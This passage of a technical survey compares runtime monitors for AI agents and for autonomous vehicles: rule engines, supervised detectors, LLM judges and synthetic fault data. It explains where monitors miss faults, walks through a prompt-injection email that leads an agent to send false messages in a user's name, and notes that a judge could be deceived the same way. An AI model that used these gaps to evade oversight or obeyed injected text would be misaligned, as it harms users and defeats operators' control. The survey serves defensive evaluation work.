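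In one of their examples, a bank transfer needs a manager's approval within 60 seconds. With made-up times, the machine would process a transfer like this:

| Time | Event in the stream | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | The agent reads an invoice | Idle |
| 12:00:10 | `tool.invoke` with the verb `bank.transfer` | Pending approval, deadline 12:01:10 |
| 12:00:25 | `approve.action` from an agent without the manager role | Pending approval |
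| 12:00:50 | `approve.action` from an agent with the manager role | Accepted |

If the last event never comes, the machine reports a violation at 12:01:10. Another component then chooses a response. The mildest is closer monitoring, and the most severe is moving the agent into a simulated environment where its actions have no outside effect.

The example rule has two gaps that a builder would need to close. The clock starts when the agent calls the transfer tool, so if the bank pays at once, the alert comes a minute after the money has gone. The rule prevents a loss only if something else holds the payment until the approval arrives. The rule also doesn't tie an approval to a particular transfer, so if an agent makes two transfers within the minute, one approval might satisfy the rule for both.

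### When the approval record arrives late

Records can arrive late or out of order, so Wang and colleagues' system holds events briefly and sorts them. They claim that events delayed longer than this may cause missed violations but "never false positives", and that the system will therefore never halt a legitimate workflow by mistake. They call this guarantee critical for companies deciding whether to adopt the system.

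The bank-transfer rule is a counterexample. Suppose the reordering window is 5 seconds and the manager approves at 12:00:50, but a network fault delays the record until 12:01:30. No approval has arrived by the 12:01:10 deadline, and an engine that waits the extra 5 seconds still reports a violation at 12:01:15. This is a false alarm, because the manager approved 40 seconds after the transfer, within the limit.

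Any rule that raises an alert when a required event is missing has this problem. Rules that forbid a sequence can have it too. For example, a rule may forbid an agent from sending an email after reading a private file. If the agent sends the email before reading the file, but the email's record arrives late, the stream shows the forbidden order. The claim does hold for a rule that forbids a single action, because a late record only delays the alert.

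Late records also cause misses. If the transfer's record arrives 30 seconds late and the engine counts from its arrival, an approval 80 seconds after the transfer would still pass. Comparing event times instead of arrival times prevents this miss but not the false alarm, because the engine can't compare a record it doesn't yet have. The operator has to choose between waiting longer, which slows every alert of this kind, and withdrawing some alerts after the agent has stopped.

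Rules also depend on what the adapters capture. Wang and colleagues note that some agent toolkits expose tool calls but little of the reasoning, so a rule about changes of goal would have nothing to match. They usually limit a pattern to fewer than ten events, partly so that people can audit it. Such short rules are easy to explain, but someone still has to think of each one. Their test used logs written by a language model, so it can't measure how many violations in real use would fall outside every rule.

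### Training on labelled faults

Supervised detection replaces the written rule with examples that carry the right answer. Yibing Liu and colleagues take this approach in *TrajAD*, which covers three types of fault:

- **Task failure:** the agent reasons wrongly or makes a wrong call, for example with an invalid parameter.
- **Process inefficiency:** the agent reaches the goal, but a shorter run would have reached it too. Cleaning the same object twice is an example.
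- **Unwarranted continuation:** the agent carries on after the task is finished, or invents a plan for a task that it cannot do because a necessary tool is missing.

The definition of inefficiency is so broad that, read literally, it makes almost every real run anomalous, because agents seldom find the shortest route. An operator who mainly wants to prevent harm would need to separate inefficiency alerts from the others.

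The detector is a version of Qwen3-4B, an open language model with about 4 billion parameters, which Liu and colleagues fine-tuned on good runs and altered copies of them. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that leaves the original weights W₀ alone and trains a small correction to them:

h = (W₀ + BA)x

Here x is the input to a layer, h is its output, and A and B are narrow matrices. If W₀ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers. With the chosen rank of 8, B is 1,000 by 8 and A is 8 by 1,000, so training adjusts only 16,000 numbers. The added matrices make up 1.8% of the whole model's parameters, and training needed only one graphics processor.

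The fine-tuned model reads the task and the run, then writes a verdict and the number of the first wrong step. Training raises the probability of the correct text, one piece at a time. Suppose the first error in an eight-step run is at step 5, and treat the verdict and the step number as one piece of text each. The loss is then

L = −log P(Anomaly | run) − log P(5 | run, Anomaly)

If the model gives "Anomaly" a probability of 0.9 and the step number "5" a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.11 + 0.69 = 0.80. Most of the loss comes from the step number, so training continues to push the model to locate the fault even after the verdict is nearly right, which training on verdicts alone would not do.

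Knowing which step was faulty makes rollback possible. The detector checks the run at fixed intervals, and when it finds a fault, it stops the agent and restores the state from just before the faulty step. With a check every five steps, the check after step 10 would detect an error made at step 6. The agent would return to its state after step 5 and retry from there without repeating the first five steps.

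More frequent checks catch errors sooner but require more computation, because each check covers the whole history so far. For a 50-step run, checking every five steps means reading 275 steps in total (5 + 10 + … + 50), while checking after every step means reading 1,275.

Rollback also requires a state that someone can restore. A program can restore a test database from a saved copy, but it can't unsend an email. Rollback also depends on identifying the right step, and TrajAD scored about 54% on a measure that required the exact step and a roughly matching description of the error. If the detector names too late a step, the agent resumes with the error still in its history. Liu and colleagues scored the detector's diagnoses but did not report how many failing runs succeeded after rollback.

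### How many faults a supervised detector needs

Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2026), in *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems*, examined when labelled faults begin to improve detection. They compared 14 detectors on simulated factory data, with 1,000 to 10,000 training examples, of which 0.05% to 20% were faulty. The test set had 40,000 examples.

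With fewer than 20 faulty examples, the best detectors were two unsupervised methods, k-nearest neighbours and the local outlier factor. The first scores an example by its distance to the closest training examples. The second compares how crowded an example's surroundings are with those of its neighbours. Detectors that used labels, including supervised classifiers and XGBOD, improved sharply at around 30 to 50 faulty examples. XGBOD is a semi-supervised method that passes the scores of unsupervised detectors to a classifier. Its advantage was clear with ten features but not with two.

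Adding healthy examples made little difference in most cases, so a large dataset doesn't make up for having too few faults. If one run in a thousand is faulty, a team needs about 30,000 runs to collect 30 faults, and somebody has to recognise them.

For software agents, 30 to 50 faulty examples are probably too few. Wheat and colleagues drew the healthy examples from three clusters and scattered the faults over a sphere around the middle one, with the same distribution in training and testing. An agent's run has far more than ten features, and new faults may not resemble earlier ones, which is when supervised methods are weakest. TrajAD's training data includes more than 28,000 faulty runs, although nobody has shown that a narrower detector would need so many.

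### A language model as judge

A builder can set up a language-model judge without labelled faults. The builder sends a general-purpose model the task, the run and a description of what counts as wrong, and asks for a verdict with reasons. This is attractive for faults that are easy to describe but hard to express as an exact rule, such as "the agent did something the user would not have wanted".

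He, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SentinelAgent*, combine judges with a map of who may talk to whom. Their interaction graph has a node for each agent and tool, and an edge for each message or tool call. Before the system runs, the monitor builds a graph of the permitted connections from the agents' configuration. During a run it builds a second graph from what actually happens. It then checks three things:

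- **Nodes:** whether each agent keeps to its role and each tool behaves as specified.
- **Edges:** whether a message or tool call contains something suspicious, such as hidden instructions.
- **Paths:** whether a chain of steps matches a known attack, even if each step looks harmless.

Language models do much of the checking of nodes and edges. For paths, a language model drafts a library of likely attacks from the agents' roles and permissions, and security experts correct and extend it. When a path matches one of these attacks, the monitor repeats the node and edge checks with a lower alert threshold. If it still finds nothing wrong along the path, it refers the case to a person.

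Their email assistant shows why the graph isn't enough by itself. One agent classifies incoming mail and passes routine messages to a second agent, which writes a reply and sends it. In the attack, a malicious email tricks the second agent into sending false information in the user's name. The path is the same in both cases:

incoming mail → classifier → responder → outgoing mail

The harmful and harmless cases differ in content. In the harmful case, the responder copies text from the malicious email instead of writing a standard reply, or it sends the reply to an unauthorised address. He and colleagues acknowledge that both cases follow the same path, but they also list the step from classifier to responder as a deviation that helped to reveal the attack. A monitor that treated this step as a deviation would flag every automatic reply.

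He and colleagues tested the design on this assistant and on Magentic-One, Microsoft's general-purpose multi-agent system. They report that it detected the attacks they staged, but they give no recall or false positive rate over a larger set of runs. The results show that the checks can work on attacks the designers had in mind. He and colleagues also assume that no attacker can compromise the monitor. That is optimistic, because the judge reads the attacker's text, and an email that can trick the responder might also contain instructions for the judge.

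A judge's performance also varies greatly from one test to another. Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, had a reported recall of 0.82 on the faults in *Trajectory Guard* but only 0.28 on those in TrajAD. The faults, the prompts and the format of the runs all differed, so it isn't clear which mattered most. Liu and colleagues conclude that general-purpose models fail to locate errors regardless of scale. However, the largest model they tested had 8 billion parameters, so their results are weak evidence about the much larger models available today.

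### What a judge costs in time

Advani timed his small detector and several judges for *Trajectory Guard*, and compared their accuracy on runs into which GPT-5 had inserted faulty steps.

| Detector | Time per run | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Guard, on a graphics processor | 32 ms | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, called by API | 557 ms | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, called by API | 603 ms | 0.93 | 0.98 |
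| GPT-4o mini, called by API | 735 ms | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Phi-3-mini, on a faster graphics processor | 892 ms | 0.80 | 0.82 |

The small detector was 17 to 23 times as fast as the judges called by API (over the network, on the provider's machines). On an ordinary processor it took 161 ms, which is only about 3.5 times as fast as the quickest judge. All three API judges missed fewer faults than the small detector, and Gemini 1.5 Flash did so with almost the same precision as the detector. For an operator who can wait half a second, these results favour an API judge over the small detector.

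The judges in this comparison date from 2024 (Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini) and 2025 (DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp), so the table doesn't show how today's judges compare on speed or accuracy. Published figures from 2026 are scarce. Snowflake's *Beyond the Prompt*, an October 2026 article by a data company that is developing its own monitor, mentions a median time below one second and an accuracy of 98.2% with "fast decision models", but only in a list of plans, and it doesn't describe a test behind either number. A median below one second might also be no faster than Advani's times.

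The runs in Advani's examples have a few short steps. A judge would take longer on a long trajectory with full tool outputs.

How much the delay matters depends on whether the agent has to wait. A judge that takes 600 ms to approve each step adds 30 seconds to a 50-step run, while a detector that takes 32 ms adds 1.6 seconds. Google Cloud avoids the delay by analysing logs separately from the agent's work. The agent then runs at full speed, but it may finish a harmful action before anyone sees the alert. Reading logs afterwards would be adequate for the inventory agent if the operator can still contact the user, but it would be too late for the $10,000 refund.

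### A cheap first pass and a careful second one

Running a strong judge on every session is expensive, so several companies use a cheaper detector to choose which sessions the judge reviews. Pogorelec describes Google's service as running a light statistical check on all traffic and flagging unusual sessions, which a language model then examines. Google Cloud's documentation also describes a closer analysis of individual tool calls within the conversation.

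An anomaly produces an alert only if both layers flag it. The recall of the whole system is therefore

R = R₁ × R₂

where R₁ is the share of all anomalies that the first layer passes on, and R₂ is the share of *those* that the judge flags. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 sessions are anomalous. The first layer passes on 60 of the 100, and the judge flags 57 of the 60. R₁ is 0.60, R₂ is 0.95 and R is 0.57. A perfect judge would raise R only to 0.60, because it never reads the other 40 anomalies.

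Lowering the first layer's threshold raises this ceiling but sends the judge more sessions. In the following example, the judge always flags 95% of the anomalies and 10% of the normal sessions it receives.

| | Strict first layer | Looser first layer |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalies passed on, out of 100 | 60 | 80 |
| Normal sessions passed on, out of 9,900 | 198 (2%) | 792 (8%) |
| Sessions the judge reads | 258 | 872 |
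| Anomalies caught | 57 | 76 |
| False alerts | about 20 | about 79 |
| Recall of the whole system | 0.57 | 0.76 |

The strict setting sends less than 3% of the traffic to the judge and has a false positive rate of 0.2%. The looser setting catches 19 more anomalies but sends the judge more than three times as many sessions.

R₂ is the judge's recall on the anomalies that the first layer passes to it, but a vendor may have measured the judge's recall on all anomalies. Suppose 60 of the 100 anomalies are loud, with hundreds of calls, and 40 are quiet. The judge alone would flag 59 of the loud ones and 31 of the quiet ones, for a recall of 0.90. If the first layer passes only the 60 loud ones to the judge, R₂ is 59/60, or 0.98, and the system's recall is 0.59. Multiplying the first layer's recall of 0.60 by the judge's overall recall of 0.90 would give 0.54, which is too low. The same shortcut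 would give too high a figure if the first layer mostly passed on anomalies that the judge is more likely to miss.

The first layer determines which faults reach the judge. A pass based on call counts would flag the inventory agent's session, but it would probably miss the script that uploaded a private key in Bühler and colleagues' experiment, because the agent ran it in a single tool call. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform* reports that Google also runs a separate service that looks for threats such as connections to known malicious addresses. That service would help here only if the attacker's server was already listed as malicious.

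Snowflake's *Dangerous Activity Detection for AI Agent Trajectories* describes a detector whose first layer is also a language model, though a cheaper one. This layer can respond to a run's content as well as its statistics, but it has to read everything. A stronger model then assesses the flagged runs using additional information, such as the user's role and the scope of any authorisation. Snowflake uses the system on about 18,000 internal runs a day and flags fewer than 0.2%, or at most about 36.

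The additional information made a large difference in a trial on about 6,000 sessions by Snowflake's own security testers. The system at first found risky activity by every participant, but it issued no alerts once it took into account what the testers had permission to do. In a separate review of 610 flagged sessions, Snowflake confirmed 21 detections and found that 561 were authorised work. The remaining 28 were possible detections or needed more context. Snowflake warns that these results do not represent accuracy in production, partly because the detector had selected the sessions. The results also can't be used to estimate R₁, because a review of flagged sessions leaves out any anomaly that the first layer missed.

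To estimate R₁, someone has to examine sessions that the first layer did not flag. In the strict example above, 40 of the 9,742 unflagged sessions are anomalous. A reviewer who read a random 1% of the unflagged sessions would find 0.4 anomalies on average, and none about two times in three, so finding none would be weak evidence that the first layer works. In its own trials, Snowflake had three reasoning models review every trace, including those that its detector had judged benign, and sent disagreements to people. This checks far more traces than a small sample would, but it can't uncover a fault that all three models overlook. Snowflake doesn't report how many misses the review found.

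### Comparing the families

Builders can combine these methods. For example, Google plans to let customers write detectors in ordinary language, combine them with fixed rules and test them on past traffic, according to Pogorelec. The table compares what each type of detector contributes, including one-class detectors, which learn from normal runs.

| Family | Data needed | Faults caught | Faults missed | Cost | Explanation given |
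|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One-class detector** | Mostly successful normal runs | Unfamiliar behaviour, including new kinds of fault | Harm that looks ordinary, and faults common in the training runs | Low per run, but needs recalibration when the agent changes | Usually a score, sometimes the strangest step |
| **Rules** | A written policy and complete, timely logs | Known violations, including wrong order or a missed deadline | Anything without a rule, or outside the logs | Very low to run, but people must write and maintain the rules | The rule and the events that broke it |
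| **Supervised detector** | Labelled faults: dozens in a simple simulation, probably many more for agents | Faults like those in training | New kinds of fault | High to prepare, moderate to run | A verdict, plus the faulty step if the labels include it |
| **Language model as judge** | A description of what is wrong, and enough context to apply it | Faults that depend on meaning or intent | Faults hidden from the record, and attacks that also deceive the judge | Often half a second or more per run, plus a fee for each call | Written reasons, which may be mistaken |
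| **Cheap first layer, then a judge** | Whatever both layers need | Faults that both layers flag | Everything that the first layer passes over | Low on most sessions, high on the flagged ones | Written reasons for flagged sessions only |

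## Monitors for vehicles, drones and robots

A runtime monitor for a vehicle, drone or robot has to raise an alert in time to prevent a crash, often within a few seconds, because a crash can't be undone. Each alert has to trigger a fallback, such as braking or landing. The monitor's input is a continuous stream of images, distances and speeds, whereas a software agent's monitor checks a list of separate actions. That check can sometimes wait until the agent has finished, because a company can still cancel an order or revoke a leaked key.

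### The deadline and the fallback

The simplest monitors compare two measured quantities. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a review of monitors for the networks that interpret sensor data, describe an industrial robot that must not hit a person. Its monitor compares the robot's braking distance with the distance to any obstacle, which a laser measures. For a machine that travels at speed v, starts to brake after a delay t and slows at a constant rate a, the stopping distance is

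d = vt + v²/(2a)

A car at 30 mph (13.4 m/s) with a delay of 0.5 seconds and a braking rate of 6 m/s² travels 6.7 metres during the delay and 15.0 metres while braking, so it needs 21.7 metres to stop. At 30 mph it covers that distance in 1.6 seconds, so braking can't prevent a collision if the alert comes less than 1.6 seconds before the car would hit the obstacle. At 60 mph it needs 73 metres, or 2.7 seconds of warning.

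A car should stop for a pedestrian but may only need to slow down for another vehicle, and a simple laser reading can't distinguish the two. The neural network that processes the camera images can, but a monitor that uses the network's output also has to check whether that output is correct.

The usual fallback is to switch to a simpler controller that doesn't depend on the suspect network. Ferreira and colleagues point out that such controllers are hard to build for machines that navigate by camera. A car often returns control to the driver, who may react too slowly, or makes an emergency stop, which can be dangerous on a motorway. A drone that has to land in a city needs a network to find ground free of people, so even its fallback depends on perception. One system for this task combines three checks, including one that examines parts of the image at higher resolution.

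A fallback also covers only the hazards its designers considered. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a test of two safety systems that respond to collision risk. Neither detected any of the faults that made the vehicle's mission impossible, because neither checked for missed checkpoints, restricted areas or the remaining budget. About 44% of missions succeeded with these systems, the same as with the faulty planner alone. A monitor that also checked whether the mission was still feasible raised the figure to 73%.

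### What the monitor reads

A monitor can read a network's inputs, its internal state or its outputs. An input monitor checks whether the network should be able to handle an image. Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, describe one for a Renault factory, where a network classifies photographs of welds. Fixed rules flag images that are too dark, too bright or blurred. An independent French laboratory tested the rules on 11,000 images and found a recall between 0.90 and 1.00, depending on the type of flaw. Precision was between 0.68 and 0.79, so 21% to 32% of the alerts were false. Rules like these work with any network, but they can't detect the network's mistakes on clear images.

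A monitor of the internal state compares the values in a network's hidden layers with the values that its training images produced. Chen and Wang (2025) measured the distance between the two in *Enhancing Safety in AI-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles Through Out-of-Distribution Monitoring*, a master's thesis supervised at Volvo Cars. The network generally detected objects less well as the distance grew, but they tested this only in CARLA, a driving simulator. Ferreira and colleagues write that the best layer to monitor changes from one dataset to another, and that researchers have no settled way to choose it.

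An output monitor checks for network outputs that make no sense, such as a pedestrian who appears, vanishes and reappears in successive video frames. Some monitors also compare the network's output with data from another sensor, for example by checking the shapes the network detects in a camera image against laser measurements.

In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Nikhil Advani (2026) tested two driving networks and found that detectors using internal state did worse than detectors using other signals. For a network that maps road lanes, a detector trained on the internal state predicted large errors with an AUC of 0.780, while one that used only the network's outputs reached 0.825. For a network that plans the car's path, the internal state gave 0.868, while the car's own motion, the driving command and the planned path together gave 0.924. Naagarajan and Streif found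 the opposite for software agents, where activations did better than text, so a builder should compare both kinds of detector on the system in question before arranging internal access.

### Single errors and lasting ones

A network that is right on 99% of frames and processes 20 frames a second makes a mistake every five seconds on average. Kaakai and Raffi argue that a single mistake rarely causes an accident, because engineers design critical systems so that no single failure is enough. Mistakes that persist are more dangerous. Fog that spoils one frame usually spoils the next, so five wrong frames in a row are more likely than the one in ten billion (0.01⁵) expected if errors were independent.

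Kaakai and Raffi therefore propose monitoring over three time scales. The monitor checks the current output against fixed limits, checks recent outputs for patterns such as oscillation, and extrapolates the trend to predict whether the output will soon cross a limit. A steering command that swings from side to side within its limits would pass the first check but fail the second. They report results only for the first check, from the weld monitor.

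### SelfOracle, a driving monitor in detail

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco et al., 2019) presents SelfOracle, an early monitor that tries to predict crashes from camera images. SelfOracle scores each image by the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained on normal driving. The idea is that the driving network will probably also perform poorly on images the autoencoder reconstructs badly.

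Stocco and Calzana fitted a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive quantities, to the reconstruction errors from normal driving. They set the alarm threshold at the value that a chosen share ε of normal errors should exceed. In their example, the fitted curve has a shape of 15 and a rate of 392, which gives a mean error of 15/392, or 0.038. The threshold is 0.056 for ε = 0.05 and 0.065 for ε = 0.01.

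SelfOracle compares the average of several recent errors with the threshold, so that one odd frame doesn't stop the car. If it averaged three frames with errors of 0.038, 0.038 and 0.080, the result would be 0.052, below the threshold of 0.056. Three frames in a row at 0.080 would trigger an alarm.

The test used three driving networks on three tracks in a simulator from Udacity, an online education company. Each network completed two laps per track in each of eight conditions, one normal and seven with rain, snow, fog, changing daylight or a combination. For each crash or departure from the road, the researchers marked a window of 30 frames, about three seconds, that ended 50 frames before the event. An alarm in this window counted as a correct prediction. They reserved the 50 frames after the window, more than four seconds, for the fallback.

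The best results came from a variational autoencoder and a similar, simpler network. The variational autoencoder scored as follows.

| Measure | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 405 of 526 (77%) | 294 of 526 (56%) |
| False positive rate in normal conditions | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| False positive rate in altered conditions | 11.9% | 5.2% |
| Precision in altered conditions | 28% | 32% |

The paper's introduction pairs the 77% recall with a false alarm rate of 1% in normal conditions, but the detailed results give 4.6% at that threshold. Each normal window lasts about three seconds, so 4.6% is roughly one false alarm per minute of ordinary driving. Precision was 28% despite an AUC of 0.92, because only about 6% of the windows in the altered conditions came before a crash or departure.

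The warning time of "up to 6 seconds" may also depend on the test tracks. When Stocco and Calzana moved the windows further from the crash, prediction became only slightly worse, even at 60 frames. They caution that this may be because the rain or darkness on their tracks built up smoothly, so the images were unusual long before the car left the road. An early alarm may therefore have been a response to the rain or darkness, with no information about when the car would crash. They also scored recordings and did not connect the alarms to a fallback, so the test doesn't measure how many crashes SelfOracle would have prevented.

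### Newer driving monitors

SelfOracle's figures are now mainly of historical interest. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) monitors Apollo, a much more complete driving system from Baidu, in the CARLA simulator. Its detector learns how signals from several parts of the driving software change together before a collision. A second component finds situations that the detector misjudges and generates similar ones in the simulator to train it further. At a false positive rate of 5% per frame, the detector's recall was up to 37.8 percentage points higher than that of the monitors it was compared with, and it took 2.49 milliseconds to run.

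The median warning time was between 2.8 and 4.2 seconds. A median is more informative than SelfOracle's maximum, but half of the warnings were shorter. The car in the braking example needs 2.7 seconds at 60 mph, so many of these warnings might come too late at that speed. At 20 frames a second, a 5% false positive rate means that one normal frame is flagged every second on average, although flagged frames probably come in clusters that an operator would count as one alarm.

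Prediction can also help test a car before it is in use. Naziri and Stocco (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, forecast where a simulated car could be a moment later, pick out near misses and vary the scenario around each one. This exposed 38% more failures than a leading failure predictor. A false alarm in simulation uses some computing time, while one on the road might cause an unnecessary emergency stop.

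### Unfamiliar input and wrong decisions

SelfOracle and the weld monitor perform out-of-distribution detection, which finds inputs that differ from the training data. Ferreira and colleagues argue that this is the wrong target for a safety monitor, because unfamiliar inputs can be harmless and a system can also make mistakes on familiar ones. The best image classifiers in their review correctly classified about 91% of the test images in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. They got the other 9% wrong even though those images came from the same source as the training images, so a perfect detector of unfamiliar input would have flagged none of these errors.

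The same alerts can score very differently on the two targets. Suppose 100 of 1,000 camera frames are foggy, and the driving network makes a wrong decision on 30 of the foggy frames and 27 of the clear ones. A monitor that flags exactly the foggy frames has perfect recall and precision as a fog detector. As a detector of wrong decisions, it has a recall of 30/57, or 0.53, and a precision of 0.30.

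This happened with SelfOracle, whose false positive rate rose from 4.6% in normal conditions to 11.9% in altered ones, where it often flagged unusual weather that the car was handling. The weld monitor's scores have a related limitation, because the laboratory counted an alert as correct if the image was noticeably degraded, even if the network had judged the weld correctly.

Ferreira and colleagues report that monitors based on a network's confidence are promising for detecting unfamiliar objects and degraded images but seem to do worse at detecting the network's errors. A separate autoencoder can also miss errors, because two networks can learn different features from the same images. It may rebuild an image well even though the driving network misreads it.

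If a car's neural network mistakes a tree for a street lamp, the car will probably drive the same way, but if the network misses a pedestrian, someone may die. Ferreira and colleagues therefore recommend also testing the monitor inside the complete system, where evaluators can see which errors lead to harm.

### What a simulator offers

Testing a complete system requires crashes, but Stocco and Calzana found none in the public road-driving datasets they considered. Their simulator automatically recorded each crash and put the car back on the road, giving them 765 labelled crashes and road departures. According to Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres on real roads to show with statistical confidence that a car's fatality rate matches that of human drivers, and a software update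 may require new evidence.

A simulator can also repeat a dangerous event with one thing changed. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a set of driving tests in CARLA, pairs each unusual route with an ordinary one at the same location and with the same traffic. If the car fails only on the unusual route, the change is the likely cause. Road data almost never allow this comparison, because no two encounters are the same. However, *Fail2Drive* does not claim that its results transfer directly to real roads.

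### The same tests on a physical car

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, measured how well such results transfer. They used a 1:16-scale electric car, an 11-metre indoor track and a simulated copy of both. They trained three driving network designs twice, once on images from the physical track and once on simulated images. During driving, they degraded the camera images with 19 effects, such as blur, fog and noise, each at five strengths. This gave 285 tests on the physical track and 285 in simulation.

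The cars failed a similar share of the tests in simulation (69%) and on the physical track (72%), but the results of individual tests agreed less well. The failure was equally severe in both settings in 58% of the tests, worse on the physical car in 27% and worse in simulation in 15%. The physical cars failed 25 (29%) of the 86 tests that the simulated cars passed. Some of this disagreement may be chance, because each test was a single lap, and some may come from the separate training. By contrast, deliberate attacks on the images did more damage in simulation in 16 of 36 tests and never did more on the physical car.

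The steering commands had similar distributions in both settings, but the car's position on the road did not. Someone who compared only the commands would have concluded that the simulator was faithful.

The networks' uncertainty, a common signal for monitors, transferred only partly from simulation to the physical car. Stocco and colleagues measured it by running a network several times with random parts switched off and comparing its outputs. Uncertainty was generally higher on the physical car, although the difference ranged from negligible to large, so a threshold set in simulation would tend to raise more alarms there. Simulated uncertainty still helped to rank the tests. Of the 86 tests that the simulated cars had passed, 42 had high uncertainty, and these included 21 of the 25 that the physical cars failed. The paper reports that the method missed only 5% of severe failures, but that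 figure is the four missed failures divided by all 86 tests. The method missed four of the 21 severe failures, or 19%.

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, avoided the problem of separate training by running the same driving systems in every setting. One system steered directly from camera images. The other located obstacles with a depth sensor and planned a path around them. The researchers tested both in full simulation, in fully physical driving and in two mixed settings. In one mixed setting, the driving system controlled the physical car but received simulated sensor data. In the other, it received real sensor data with virtual objects added. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or with the car leaving the track.

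| System and scenario | Physical car and sensors | Full simulation | Physical car, simulated sensor data | Physical car, virtual objects in real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, obstacles on and after a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth sensor, obstacles on and after a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Depth sensor, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

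Simulation produced failures that did not happen on the physical car and missed others that did. The samples are small, and only the difference between 0 of 5 and 5 of 5 is clearly too large to be chance. The camera system had learned from real images, so in that case the simulated images may have been the unfamiliar input.

To find the cause of the depth-sensor failures, the researchers gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles. The physical car then completed all eight runs. The simulator also modelled the car's movement inaccurately, making left turns 45% too tight in one test, but perception errors explained the depth-sensor failures. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study across several companies, supports this explanation. Engineers said that lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour are costly or difficult to reproduce, and that a simulator good enough for testing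 planning may be unsuitable for testing perception.

Both experiments used small cars indoors, and Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues warn that results from scaled cars may not transfer to full-size vehicles. Neither experiment ran a monitor like SelfOracle both in simulation and on a physical car, but the table suggests how much its accuracy could differ between the two. A monitor that predicted all five of the camera system's simulated failures would have a recall of 100%. If it raised the same five alerts on the physical car, all of them would be false alarms.

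## How synthetic data yields an accuracy figure

Developers of driving monitors use simulators to generate crashes because real ones are too rare. Developers of monitors for software agents also have too few real faults, and many use a language model to write synthetic ones. The accuracy they publish depends on how the model made the faults, who labelled them and where the developers set the detection threshold.

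### Why developers make their own faults

If one run in a thousand is faulty, a team that wants a test set with 15% faulty runs has to discard more than 99% of its normal runs. Companies also rarely share their logs, and labelling takes time. Snowflake's reviewers had to examine 610 flagged sessions to confirm 21 detections.

Engineers can deliberately cause faults in a running system, but this is slow and covers few kinds of fault. Li, Shan and colleagues (2025) note in *AnomalyGen* that it took more than 26 days to collect about 208,000 log messages from ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates groups of servers. A standard dataset from Hadoop, a system for processing data on many machines, comes from two test programs and three kinds of injected fault: machine crashes, network failures and full disks. A detector could score perfectly on this dataset without being tested on any other kind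 of fault.

Li and colleagues generate logs without running the system. Their software finds the paths through the source code that lead to a log entry, and a language model works out the entries each path would produce. Rules based on expert knowledge then label the anomalous sequences. The resulting dataset has 38 to 95 times as many kinds of log event as existing datasets. Adding it to the training data raised the F1 scores of three detectors by only 1.8% on average, perhaps because the benchmark contains few of the new events, so training on them has little effect on the score.

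Another advantage of synthetic faults over real ones is that the developer knows where they are, so nobody has to label them afterwards. The developer can also produce behaviour that nobody would want to provoke in a live bank or hospital.

### Wrong steps added to good runs

For *Trajectory Guard*, Advani took good runs from two public collections. Galileo covers business tasks in fields such as banking and telecoms, with each step written as a short command. AgentAlign contains harmless tasks whose steps are structured tool calls. Advani then prompted GPT-5 to insert one, two or three steps into a good run. The inserted steps had to suit the subject and the format but make no sense in the sequence.

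In one telecoms run, the agent checks roaming charges, adds international calling, upgrades a phone and transfers a landline. The faulty copy swaps two of these steps and adds two more, a search for new applications to download and a check for scheduled tower maintenance. Neither addition would do harm. Other faulty copies contain a command to delete a file at a risky location. Each of these copies counts as one anomaly in the score, and Advani describes no human check that the altered runs were wrong.

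The detector scored as follows on runs that it had not seen in training.

| Source | Normal runs | Faulty runs | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galileo | 250 | 248 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| AgentAlign | 750 | 588 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Both | 1,000 | 836 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

The paper gives no false positive rate, but a reader can work it out from the counts. A recall of 0.86 on Galileo means the detector caught about 213 of the 248 faulty runs. If those were 90% of its alerts, it raised about 237 alerts, of which 24 were false, or almost 10% of the 250 normal runs. The same calculation for AgentAlign gives about 29 false alarms in 750 normal runs, or 4%. The detector therefore flagged normal runs more than twice as often on Galileo as on AgentAlign, although its F1 scores on the two datasets look similar (0.88 and 0.94).

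The threshold also affects these figures. Advani chose the threshold with the highest F1 on a validation set that was half faulty, which would often be the wrong choice for a system in which faults are rare. Suppose a low threshold catches 91% of faults and flags 5% of normal runs, while a high one catches 70% and flags 1%. With 1,000 faulty and 1,000 normal runs, the low threshold has an F1 of 0.93 and the high one 0.82. If only 100 of 10,000 runs are faulty, the low threshold's F1 falls to 0.27 and the high one's to 0.52.

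The overall F1 also depends on the length of the test runs. F1 was 0.96 on runs of two to five steps and 0.87 on runs of eleven or more, so a test with more short runs would have produced a higher overall score.

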